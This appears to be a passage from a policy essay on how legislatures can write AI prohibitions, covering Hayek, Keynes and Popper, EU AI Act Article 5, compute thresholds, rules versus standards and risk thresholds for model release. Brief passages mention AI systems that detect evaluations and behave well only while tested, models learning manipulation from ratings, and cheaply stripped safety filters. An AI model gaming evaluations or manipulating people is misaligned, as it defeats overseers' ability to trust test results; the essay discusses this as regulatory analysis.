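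A duty to "make AI development safe and beneficial" would probably get more votes, since hardly anyone could oppose it, but it wouldn't tell an agency how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. One developer might want to release a model that will make legal advice cheap and put a lot of clerks out of work. Another might want to publish its model for anyone to download, which would help small firms and university researchers but make misuse much harder to stop. To decide whether these releases are beneficial, the agency would have to rank the clients against the clerks, and the firms and researchers against the possible victims. It could approve one model and refuse an identical one the next day, and nobody could show that it had broken its duty, because it could defend both decisions as beneficial to somebody.

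Hayek makes the same complaint about a declaration of human rights drafted by the novelist H. G. Wells, which guaranteed the right to buy and sell in quantities and with reservations "compatible with the common welfare". Governments claim that every restriction they impose on trade serves the common welfare, so the guarantee prevents none of them. He is similarly suspicious of "fair" and "reasonable" in statutes because they leave more and more to whoever decides the particular case.

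The word "beneficial" causes most of the problem with the AI duty. A duty to make AI development "safe" would work somewhat better, since people agree more about harms than about benefits. But the agency would still have to decide whether lost jobs and compulsive chatbot use count as harms alongside epidemics, and how much of each to tolerate. A legislature could fix this by listing the harms it means and setting a limit for each, which would produce a set of narrow prohibitions much like the ones the middle position started with.

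A duty can pass the test and still be unwise, because a legislature can fully agree on a foolish aim and experts can carry it out without making any political choices. Duties also meet the test to different degrees. Hayek describes a range, from state functions that practically everyone supports, through those with a solid majority, to matters on which there are almost as many opinions as people. The nerve-agent duty is near the end with the most agreement, the "beneficial" duty is near the end with the least, and much proposed AI law would fall in between.

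### Keynes's letter

John Maynard Keynes read *The Road to Serfdom* on his way to the Bretton Woods conference on the post-war monetary system, and wrote to Hayek about it on 28 June 1944. In the letter, which Skidelsky (2006) quotes at length in *Hayek versus Keynes*, he called it "a grand book" and said he was in "deeply moved agreement" with virtually all of its moral and philosophical position. His serious criticism was that Hayek admitted the extreme was impossible and a line had to be drawn somewhere, but gave "no guidance whatever as to where to draw it". Keynes added that this admission left Hayek "done for" by his own argument, because Hayek was trying to persuade people that a single inch towards planning would lead them over the precipice. Keynes guessed that a middle course was much more practicable than Hayek thought.

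Eight days later The Spectator (1944) said something similar. Its columnist wrote that Hayek might be right logically, but that the British disliked carrying premises to their logical conclusions. He recommended *The Middle Way*, a 1938 book by the politician Harold Macmillan, who would have left new industries to private enterprise, reorganised established ones whose capacity exceeded demand, and put public utilities under direct or indirect state control. Hayek thought this kind of mixture unworkable. Macmillan's plan also differs from the middle position on AI, despite its name. A government that followed it would leave AI developers alone while their industry was young and take control once it resembled the electricity supply, regardless of how dangerous their models were.

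Skidelsky finds Keynes's criticism cogent. Hayek wanted the state to provide a safety net, for instance, but had no principle for how high to set it. Skidelsky adds that perfectly general rules, such as conscription, can be highly coercive. A law that forbade everyone to train an AI model larger than GPT-2 would treat all developers alike, and it would shut down most of the industry. Hayek's distinctions help a legislature avoid the wrong kind of power, but they don't help it decide how many hazards to ban or how strictly. His only guidance there is to compare benefits with costs, and people will often disagree about the comparison.

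Keynes was right that Hayek hadn't said how far to go, but he was less convincing when he said that this left Hayek "done for". Keynes treated every intervention as a step along a single scale from no planning to total planning. On Hayek's view, a ban on a poison differs in kind from central direction. A legislature can add hazard rules for decades without fixing a price or choosing a producer. Hayek's position would fail only if hazard rules tended to turn into specific orders. That can happen, as with the laboratory that tests four models a year, but it takes a particular mistake, which people can notice and correct.

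Later history doesn't support a strong version of the slippery-slope argument either. Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways in the late 1940s, kept holding free elections, and half a century later had sold most of what it had nationalised. Skidelsky thinks this kind of evidence can't refute Hayek, because Hayek was warning about where central planning leads, not predicting that any country would get there. Skidelsky also sees some signs of a slide in Britain by the 1970s, before Margaret Thatcher reversed course. But if no outcome could count against the warning, it is little help in judging how likely the slide is.

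Keynes wanted more planning, in a society whose leaders and citizens largely shared Hayek's morals. "Dangerous acts can be done safely in a community which thinks and feels rightly", he wrote. A 2014 Econlib commentary on the letter takes this to mean that government can be unlimited as long as the best people are in charge. One reader objected that Keynes mentions neither unlimited government nor people in charge. The reader has a point about the wording, since Keynes was writing about a whole community.

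On either reading, Keynes relied on attitudes that may not last. Skidelsky replies that when dangerous acts by governments become routine, the public gradually forgets why they are dangerous. An AI agency with a vague mandate might do very well for five years under an admirable first director, but the same mandate would then pass to a successor who might use it less well.

Keynes also warned that applying Hayek's philosophy in full would fail in practice and leave people disillusioned with it. Skidelsky applies this to Germany, where the Depression cut industrial output by 40 percent and put six million people out of work. He thinks it highly unlikely that Hitler would have come to power without the Depression. If that is right, laissez-faire can also lead to central direction, through a disaster. A legislature that had no rule about nerve agents before an attack might well vote for sweeping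 emergency powers in the week after one. A few hazard rules passed in calmer times could therefore make central direction less likely. One case from the 1930s, with many other causes at work, is thin support for a general law, but it does weaken the assumption that doing nothing is safe for people who fear state control.

### Popper's order of preference

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) offered something close to the guidance that Keynes found missing. He accepted that the state must intervene in the economy and distinguished two ways of doing so. The state can design a legal framework that protects people, such as laws limiting what the owner of an animal may do with it. Or it can empower officials to act, within certain limits, as they think necessary to achieve the government's current aims. Popper wanted democracies to use the legal framework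 wherever it would work and to keep official discretion for cases it couldn't handle.

Popper's main reason is that people can learn from mistakes in a law much more easily than from mistakes in an official's day-to-day decisions. Citizens can read a law, argue about it, see how it turns out and change it, but outsiders seldom know what information or principle lay behind an official's decision. Popper also thought that discretion tends to grow once people accept it as a normal method, because each decision creates a need for further adjustments that a slow-moving legal framework can't make.

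A middle position could slide towards central direction without anybody intending it. Suppose an agency settles a doubtful case by phoning the developer and agreeing on extra safeguards. Other developers don't know what it agreed or why, so they phone too. After a few years the private agreements matter more than the statute. If the agency instead publishes its reasons and treats the next similar case the same way, the decision becomes part of a framework that outsiders can examine.

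Popper allows both methods and ranks them, whereas Hayek claims that a mixture must work badly. Popper's view suits the middle position better, because experts who apply rules to new technology will always need some discretion.

### Is predictability the right reason?

General rules may also need a better defence than the economic one Hayek gave them. Kogelmann (2026) points out in *Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law* that if law must be predictable so that people can plan their lives, free markets are a problem too. The car ruined the plans of people who had trained to drive a horse and buggy, and AI may do the same to newly qualified radiologists. A sudden change in the law could hurt them just as badly, so Hayek needs to explain why people should be protected from one and not the other.

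An economist might answer that both kinds of upset create uncertainty, but the car made society richer, while an arbitrary decree usually makes it poorer. Kogelmann thinks this answer covers too little, because a state could keep its company law clear and stable while its rules about worship and speech were secret and constantly changing. Economic growth might hardly suffer, but those rules would still be wrong. He proposes replacing Hayek's ideal of a planned life with one from John Stuart Mill, in which people live well by exercising their creativity. Markets give them room to do that, and the Rule of Law makes it harder for states to stop them.

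Kogelmann then uses AI as an example. Nobody in 2010 could have predicted the rise of chatbots, he says, so a law banning them in advance would have needed hopelessly vague wording, such as a ban on spreading information by electronic means. A government could instead forbid all innovation it hadn't approved. That rule would be clear enough, but he expects officials to hand out approvals unequally.

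Kogelmann's puzzle weakens Hayek's economic reason for general rules but doesn't affect his political one, which is about favouritism. The point about vagueness also depends on what the legislature is trying to ban. In 2010 it could have banned the release of software that coaches a beginner through making a nerve agent without knowing what a chatbot was, because such a rule describes the harm and not the technology. Kogelmann also mentions the time when every new corporation needed parliament's consent, but he doesn't show that requiring approval makes unequal treatment unavoidable. Unequal treatment seems less likely where approval depends on everyone passing the same published test.

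His requirement that law be stable is harder to meet. He says it rules out a government that changes its regulatory policies every six months, and tests for AI models may need revising about that often. A developer could start training under one test and finish under another. The legislature can keep the prohibition fixed while experts update the tests, so developers always know what they must not release. But a model that would have passed last year's test can fail a stricter one, and then the experts have tightened the rule without a vote.

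## How can a legislature write the prohibitions and duties?

A rule's wording limits how far experts can tighten it without a vote, so legislators who want to keep control must word it carefully. They first choose a trigger, the fact that makes a prohibition apply. Drafters of AI laws have used or proposed five triggers: a person's intent, the system's use, the resulting harm, the system's capabilities, and the computing power used to train it. None of these matches danger exactly, so a ban that relies on any one of them will miss some dangerous cases and catch some harmless ones.

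### Intent and use

Texas based its prohibitions on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also forbids systems meant to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone don't prove that intent. The test is narrower for child sexual abuse material, where the developer must have had the sole intent of producing or distributing it.

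Legislators can prohibit developing or releasing AI with intent to cause harm without knowing how a model works, and courts have judged intent for centuries. But such a law would not cover a company that releases a model capable of guiding a novice through making a pathogen, if the company only meant to sell it to biologists. The law would also apply to someone who tries to build a chatbot that talks strangers into suicide but produces one too incoherent to persuade anybody. That seems a smaller problem, since criminal law punishes other failed attempts too.

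A legislature could instead base its rules on the user's intent. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) point out that many harmful uses of AI, including cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens, are already crimes. But they add that the developer often can't see the context that separates a harmful use from a beneficial one. For example, a toxicology student may ask the same question as someone planning a poisoning.

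The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI according to how it is used. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, originally prohibited eight practices. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet, and inferring the emotions of workers or students. A company that violates Article 5 risks a fine of €35 million, or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

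The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take about 135 pages to explain the apparently plain prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Article 5 bars a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. A broadcaster may use software to count how often a newsreader smiles, but not to infer that she is happy. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, so software may infer emotions from what someone writes but not from their typing rhythm, which counts as biometric.

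An employer could therefore use software to identify resentful workers from the wording of their messages without violating this ban, although data protection law might forbid it. A small team would probably violate the ban by using a program that detects strain in their voices and suggests a rest, even if every member wanted it, because Article 5 makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons but not for consent.

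Even a fairly specific ban leaves its interpreters a lot to decide. The Commission says the prohibitions should be read narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and bring the highest fines. Yet it reads both "emotions" and "workplace" broadly, extending the latter to job applicants and volunteers. There may be good reasons for each choice, but neither follows from the general policy of reading narrowly. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

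Legislators can also write the exceptions themselves, as they did for live facial recognition by police in public places. The original text of Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allows it only for purposes such as finding an abducted person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. The legislature therefore chose which purposes justify an exception but left someone outside the police to decide whether each use is strictly necessary.

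The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so even a ban in Article 5 written for rogue agents would probably have missed the break-ins of 2026. For similar reasons, Anderljung and Korinek argue that governments must also regulate how companies develop frontier models and make them available. California's government has proposed such a rule, which would limit AI that builds AI.

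### Harm, capability and computing power

A law triggered only by harm would do nothing about the biology model until an epidemic had started. It would also apply to a diagnostic program that finds more tumours than doctors do but misses one that a doctor would have seen. Few people would call that program dangerous overall, but the patient whose tumour it missed has suffered harm.

Article 5's ban on manipulation shows how drafters can soften both problems. The European Commission lists four conditions that must all hold. Somebody must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed choice, so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made. And those decisions must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.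 The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm or the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or develop them during training because people gave it better ratings when it used them.

If a rule covers harm that is "reasonably likely", authorities can act before anyone gets hurt. But they then have to forecast harm rather than show that it has happened, which requires expert judgement.

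Of the possible triggers, capability seems closest to the danger itself. A law that forbids releasing models that give novices substantial help with pathogens, for example, uses this trigger, but it would miss a model whose dangerous ability nobody has found yet. Anderljung and Korinek recall that researchers had been using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before they discovered that it reasoned much better when asked to think step by step. An unchanged model could therefore pass every test in March and fail in December. A plain capability ban would also catch a model that can design pathogens but runs only inside a secure laboratory, where vetted researchers use it to make vaccines.

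The legislature also has to say whether experts should test the model with its safeguards on or off. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study which found that less than $200 of technical resources was enough to strip the safety filters from a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. The regulator would learn very little from testing a model released in that way with its safeguards on.

Schuett and colleagues also point out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a legislature can't sensibly use them to decide who must take precautions before training starts. Computing power avoids this problem because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. The EU puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports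 from developers above 10²⁶.

A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the calculations as

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU's line. Another 2 trillion tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and over the line, although the two models would be nearly identical.

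Schuett and colleagues call computing power a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. A small model trained only on genetic data might fall far below a threshold based on computing power and still help someone design a virus, while a very large model that only forecasts the weather could exceed it.

Computing power therefore works better as a filter than as the test for a ban. Developers must assess models above the threshold, and their other duties depend on the results. A legislature could also prohibit models that the assessment shows to have a dangerous ability named in the law. This spares most developers the cost of testing, but the small genetics model still falls below the threshold and goes untested.

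### The EU's two newest bans

ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Both will apply from 2 December. The first covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual material showing an identifiable person without consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

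The final EU bans both reach beyond systems designed to create the prohibited material, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Bans limited to such systems would cover "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs, but miss a general image generator that does the same thing when asked. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the provisional deal of May 2026 prohibited selling a system for the purpose of creating such material, or selling one "without reasonable safety measures" against it. In Texas, the company behind a general image generator would almost certainly escape the ban on abuse material, because producing it was not the company's sole intent.

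The EU's wording still omits some harmful material and may prohibit some legitimate uses. A fake video of a teacher accepting a bribe could ruin her, but neither ban covers it because it isn't sexual. Read literally, the ban on intimate material might cover a program that shows a surgeon how a reconstruction would look on an unconscious accident victim, who can't consent. Consent is irrelevant to the ban on child abuse material, but Orrick notes that member states can apply a "without right" defence, which would let them protect people such as police officers who have to handle it.

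The word "reasonable" creates a different difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts is good enough, and whether it still is when users make a million attempts a day. This decision is more technical than political, since the legislature has made its purpose clear, but even an engineer could not find the answer in the text of the law.

### Shorter and more sweeping bans

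In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks for a list of prohibitions so short and plain that a welder and a senator could both tell when someone had broken one. His examples include "Do not deceive", "Do not cause harm" and "Do not exploit the vulnerable". He worries that long documents give lawyers room to negotiate.

These rules are easy to remember, but people would apply them differently. A chatbot that plays a murderer in a detective game says false things, and a truthful medical answer can cause great distress. Article 5's four conditions are roughly what a legislature needs to write to make "do not deceive" enforceable by fines. Reif accepts that his list would need a long body of interpretation, as the biblical commandments did. A slogan is a poor basis for a fine of 7 percent of turnover, but it can still be useful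 as a statement of a law's purpose, because citizens can hold the interpreters to it.

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They urged governments to agree internationally on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had announced no such agreement by early October 2026. The call left the final list of red lines to governments, which probably made it easier to sign. Hayek imagined a similar case, in which a parliament votes for a plan before anyone has written one.

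The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", so no company could lift the ban by showing that its own system was safe.

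The ban would apply to a capability that no system had when the signatories wrote, and a developer can measure it only after training the model. A law that forbade development would need an earlier sign, and computing power is the obvious candidate despite its faults. The two conditions for lifting the ban fit the middle position's division of labour fairly well, because scientists would judge safety and the public would judge whether it wants the technology at all. But the statement defines neither condition. One government might want agreement from 90 percent of researchers and a referendum, while another might accept a report from a panel it had appointed and a favourable opinion poll. If the law didn't settle this, whoever certified the consensus could end the ban.

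### When is a specific rule worth writing?

A legal standard, such as "reasonable safety measures" or "scientific consensus", is an open-ended test whose content is decided by whoever applies it. (A technical standard is a written specification of methods or measurements.) A specific rule sets the content in advance. Both legal standards and specific rules can be general, because both can apply to everyone without naming anyone, though Hayek distrusted the open-ended kind.

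Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic comparison of rules and standards. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, or driving at an unreasonable speed, which is a standard. The rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study roads and accidents before choosing the number. But it takes less work to apply, because a driver only has to look at the speedometer and a court only has to establish the speed. Under the standard, drivers, police and judges have to work out what is reasonable every time. So a specific rule makes sense when people will apply it often.

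Suppose it costs 10 million more to write a specific test for frontier models than to write "take reasonable care", and the specific test saves 50,000 each time somebody applies it. (These figures are invented.) The number of applications needed to recover the cost is

extra cost of writing ÷ saving per application = 10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200.

Five developers that each release four models a year would apply the test 20 times a year, so it would take ten years to pay for itself. Frontier AI changes much faster than that. If new kinds of model made the test useless after two years, it would have cost 10 million and saved only 2 million. The country would need 25 such developers to break even in that time.

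Speed limits pass this calculation easily because they apply to millions of drivers every day. A ban on reading employees' emotions probably passes too, since it applies to every employer in the EU. The case against specific rules is strongest for training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do.

The result depends on what counts as an application. If developers had to repeat the test for every major update, and each developer made 40 such updates a year, the rule would pay for itself in one year. But open-ended duties also get cheaper to apply with use because, as Kaplow observes, a court's decision about what a standard requires can guide later cases much as a rule would. If published decisions halved the saving to 25,000, the specific test would need 400 applications to pay for itself, which would take twenty years at the original rate.

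The sum also leaves out the harm from wrong decisions. If a precise test stopped one catastrophic release that a vague duty would have let through, that would justify the 10 million. But a dangerous model could just as easily pass a precise test that had gone out of date. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for deciding how to write reporting requirements than how to write a ban on helping people make pathogens.

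Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, makes a related argument in *Problems With Rules* (1995). Legislators can't foresee every situation, so their rules fit some cases badly, and changing circumstances make the fit worse. People can also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised when they were undergoing an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it ended. The Commission describes a similar danger in AI, where a system learns to tell when it is being evaluated and stops misbehaving until the evaluation ends. Sunstein adds that strict rules may only hide discretion, as when a police officer who thinks a speed limit is foolish decides which drivers to stop.

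Because frontier AI has few firms and changes fast, legislators have good reason to choose open-ended duties for it. But such duties leave more decisions to experts, because whoever applies "reasonable care" to a new model also decides what the phrase means. This conflicts with Hayek's advice to delegate only once the legislature has agreed on a definite aim.

Legislators can reduce the conflict by specifying the harm and leaving the method open. A rule such as "Take reasonable care that no model you release gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen capable of mass casualties" leaves developers free to choose their tests and safeguards. It also stops an agency from adding harms of its own, which a duty to make AI "beneficial" would allow. A description of the harm is also less likely to go out of date than a required method, since people will still want to avoid epidemics when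 the present tests are obsolete.

### Principles and plans

Specialists in regulation distinguish two kinds of duty that let companies choose the method. Principles-based regulation sets a broad goal, and each company works out how to meet it. Management-based regulation requires companies to study their own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it.

For the biology model, a specific rule might require a trial with 60 novices under a published protocol. A principle might require the developer to keep the risk of a pathogen release very low. A management duty would require the developer to write down how the model could help someone make a pathogen, what tests would reveal this and who inside the company can stop the model's release, and then show an auditor that it had followed this plan. An inspector can check whether a company followed its plan much more easily than whether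 it met a goal, although Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat principles and management duties, both open-ended, as much the same.

British financial regulators use principles. For example, firms have to show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, but they get no complete list of what is fair. Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) describes several ways in which this system can undermine itself. Firms that are free to choose their methods may copy each other or play safe, because they can't tell what the regulator will accept. A regulator has to punish some breaches, or nobody takes the principles seriously. But if it punishes firms for breaches they couldn't have foreseen, they stop trusting it and ask for detailed rules.

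Cary Coglianese and David Lazer make the case for requiring companies to plan in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Government can intervene when a company plans, when it acts or when the results appear. It can prescribe equipment if companies are similar enough for the same equipment to suit them all. It can set a target for results if it can measure them cheaply. Requiring a plan suits industries where companies differ a lot and results are hard to measure. In food safety, one of their examples, processors must find where contamination could get in, set up controls there and keep records.

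Frontier AI clearly meets the condition that outcomes are hard to measure, because nobody can count the epidemics a safeguard prevented. The condition that companies differ fits less well, because only a few companies train frontier models and the models are broadly similar. Some practices, such as protecting a model from theft, might therefore suit every company. California's SB 53 is largely a management-based law, because it has companies design and disclose their own risk management.

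The weakness of management duties is that a company can write an impressive plan and still control very little. An auditor who checks only that the paperwork is complete would miss this. A legislature can require auditors to test some of the safeguards themselves, but the auditors would then need the same rare skills as the developer's own staff.

### Starting with principles and adding rules later

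Schuett and colleagues propose that governments begin mostly with broad principles, such as keeping frontier systems "safe and secure", and closely supervise how companies interpret them. Regulators would need powers to get information and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Before deploying a system, a developer might also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. As good practice emerges and regulators gain skill, more of the principles would become specific rules.

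They consider nine safety practices and ask how specifically legislation, an agency's regulations and voluntary standards should each describe them. Legislators could already list the information that developers must report about their models. But even voluntary standards should not prescribe methods for preventing misuse, because a technique that looks best this year may not next year. A standards body could instead set an objective, such as how reliably a model must keep refusing harmful requests when users try to get around its refusals.

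Biosafety shows what such a system might look like once practice has matured. American guidelines sort biological agents into levels and give laboratories detailed instructions for each, down to where to put the handwashing sinks. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules for power plants, but from the 1990s officials moved towards principles because the rules were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the government started out knowing more than industry, whereas with AI the companies know more.

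Schuett and colleagues' proposal rests on seven assumptions, some of which seem safe. Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertain rules. Many safety practices are still new, and a regulator that fixed them in law today would probably choose some bad ones. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices even though they don't know enough to write detailed rules. Judging a practice is usually easier than inventing one, but regulators still have to understand the subject. Close supervision matters most in the early years, when regulators have the fewest people capable of it. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up this expertise urgently. If governments don't, companies will interpret the principles for themselves with nobody able to correct them, and the result will be close to self-regulation.

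The move from principles to rules may also never happen. Companies that have spent years developing their own interpretation of the principles will want to keep it, and a regulator may like having discretion. Legislators could set a deadline in the statute for the agency to either publish specific tests or explain publicly why it can't.

Their suggested principles also leave open how much risk to accept. One is that developers must reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Anderljung and Korinek go further and say that regulators should probe the evidence and "determine what risks are acceptable", though they also want governments and affected people to be involved in such decisions. Under the middle position, the legislature decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can do so without choosing any tests or safeguards.

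## Where does technical judgement end and political judgement begin?

Suppose a legislature requires frontier developers to "keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low". Experts could measure the risk, and the legislature could decide how much of it is acceptable. American regulators of toxic chemicals customarily divide their work this way. The legal scholar Howard Latin describes the two halves as risk assessment, which is ostensibly scientific, and risk management, in which officials weigh competing interests and values.

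But no instrument measures the risk of catastrophe. Before anyone can judge whether a new model meets the duty, someone must define a catastrophe, choose which threats to examine, design a test, estimate a probability, set a risk threshold and decide about release. Almost every step mixes fact with choice, and readers can easily confuse the two when the same experts present both in one report.

### From a duty to a test

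The definition of a catastrophe is almost entirely a political choice. Allen and colleagues define catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that could overturn "the whole structure and survival of a community". Read literally, this covers the destruction of a town of 3,000 people, but perhaps not an epidemic that kills a million people scattered across every continent, because no community would collapse. A legislature could instead set a threshold number of deaths. Experts can warn that some definitions are hard to apply, but they can't determine by experiment whether the threshold should be 1,000 deaths or 10,000.

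Experts can help more with choosing which threats to test for. They can say which routes to catastrophe are plausible for a given model and what testing for each would cost. But if the budget covers only tests for pathogens and cyberattacks, somebody has decided to leave the other threats untested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety policies, criticises one developer for having no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

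The testers then have to choose a baseline, as in the trial of the biology model. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they don't all use the same baseline.

The statistics also involve a less visible choice about how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen without the model, and 30 percent can with it. A trial with 30 novices in each group, judged at the usual 5 percent level of significance, would miss this difference about half the time. If the model gave no help at all, the same trial would raise a false alarm at most about one time in twenty. The developer is therefore much better protected against a false alarm than the public is against a missed danger.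 The testers could recruit more novices or accept more false alarms, but they can't decide how to balance the two errors from statistics alone.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this problem occurs throughout science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of a harmful mistake in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

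Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's statement that the common significance levels, including 5 percent, have no rigid theoretical justification. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He asks why they considered that probability high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

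Under his argument, test results are still facts. Whether 9 of the 30 novices completed the task doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of AI companies. People make a value judgement when they conclude from that count that the model is safe.

### Questions that science cannot answer

Some facts also can't be established. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but science can't answer. One of his examples was the effect of a small dose of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for people, would raise the mutation rate by half a percent if the effect is proportional to the dose. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence, or 195 million at 60 percent.

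He also considered catastrophic reactor accidents. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to one and combine the known failure rates of the parts, which gives a probability of perhaps 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Nobody can run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check the figure, and even that would produce only about one accident if the figure were right. Engineers also can't prove that the list is complete.

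The probability that a model will cause an epidemic is hard to establish for the same reasons. Experts can estimate how much help the model gives, how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed, then multiply the estimates. But they can't check the result by releasing the model thousands of times and counting the epidemics, and they may have overlooked some way the model could cause one.

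*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that arguments for a model's safety often rely on two premises. The first is that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see weaker, precursor abilities before a dangerous one appears. A single test can't establish either premise, and researchers took months to find out how well GPT-3 could reason, which casts doubt on the first premise.

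Tests still provide useful evidence, though more for some conclusions than for others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model unable to do a dangerous task in a test is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions perfectly and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

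A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI. A legislature might reasonably wait for a larger trial next year that could show how much a model helps novices. But no trial will show how many people will try to start an epidemic in 2035, so waiting for that answer would itself be a decision.

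### A threshold for release

Suppose the experts nevertheless agree on a probability, p, that a model is dangerous. Withholding a safe model causes a loss B, which includes the research and medical benefits people would have had. Releasing a dangerous one causes a loss L. Whether to release the model depends on which mistake has the larger expected loss.

If the developer releases the model, the expected loss is p × L. If the developer withholds it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B, because withholding is a mistake only if the model was safe. Withholding is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

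p > B/(B + L).

If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 1 percent. If L is 9 times B, it is 10 percent. With an expert estimate of 3 percent, release is therefore forbidden in the first case and permitted in the second, although the model and the evidence are the same.

The formula follows from the rule of choosing the action with the best expected result, which Richard Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). His example is someone deciding whether to skate on a lake that may not be frozen hard enough. The skater needs to know how likely the ice is to hold and how much an afternoon's skating is worth compared with a soaking, and an ice expert can't tell him the second.

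Experts can supply p and some of the facts behind B and L, such as how many people an epidemic might kill or a new drug might save. The ratio between the losses is a public choice, because it depends on how people weigh sudden deaths against slow ones, or strangers' lives against their own access to medicine. A threshold of 1 percent means the public would hold back up to 99 safe models to stop one dangerous one, a trade-off people can debate without knowing any biology.

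The legal burden of proof is closely related to this ratio. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent, and a model could go on sale as long as it was more likely safe than not. With a threshold of 1 percent, the developer has to make the experts 99 percent sure that the model is safe.

The formula is too simple to be a statute. It ignores the options of testing for another month or releasing the model only to hospitals. It also assumes that everyone wants to minimise expected loss, which is false. Jeffrey discusses a more cautious rule, minimax, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax, if L were greater than B, nobody could release a model unless p were zero. Jeffrey thought this too cautious as a general policy but sensible in some conditions, though he admitted that nobody had a good account of those conditions. So the choice of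 rule is also partly political.

Once a legislature has fixed the rule and the ratio, the release decision needs only an estimate of p. Developers' own policies are a long way from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 4 percent for how it set its risk tolerance. The graders called the developer's promise to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level vague and discretionary. They wanted it to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do a certain thing. A developer can apply such a threshold without stating how likely a disaster is or how much risk it would accept.

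### Can experts give the probability and stop there?

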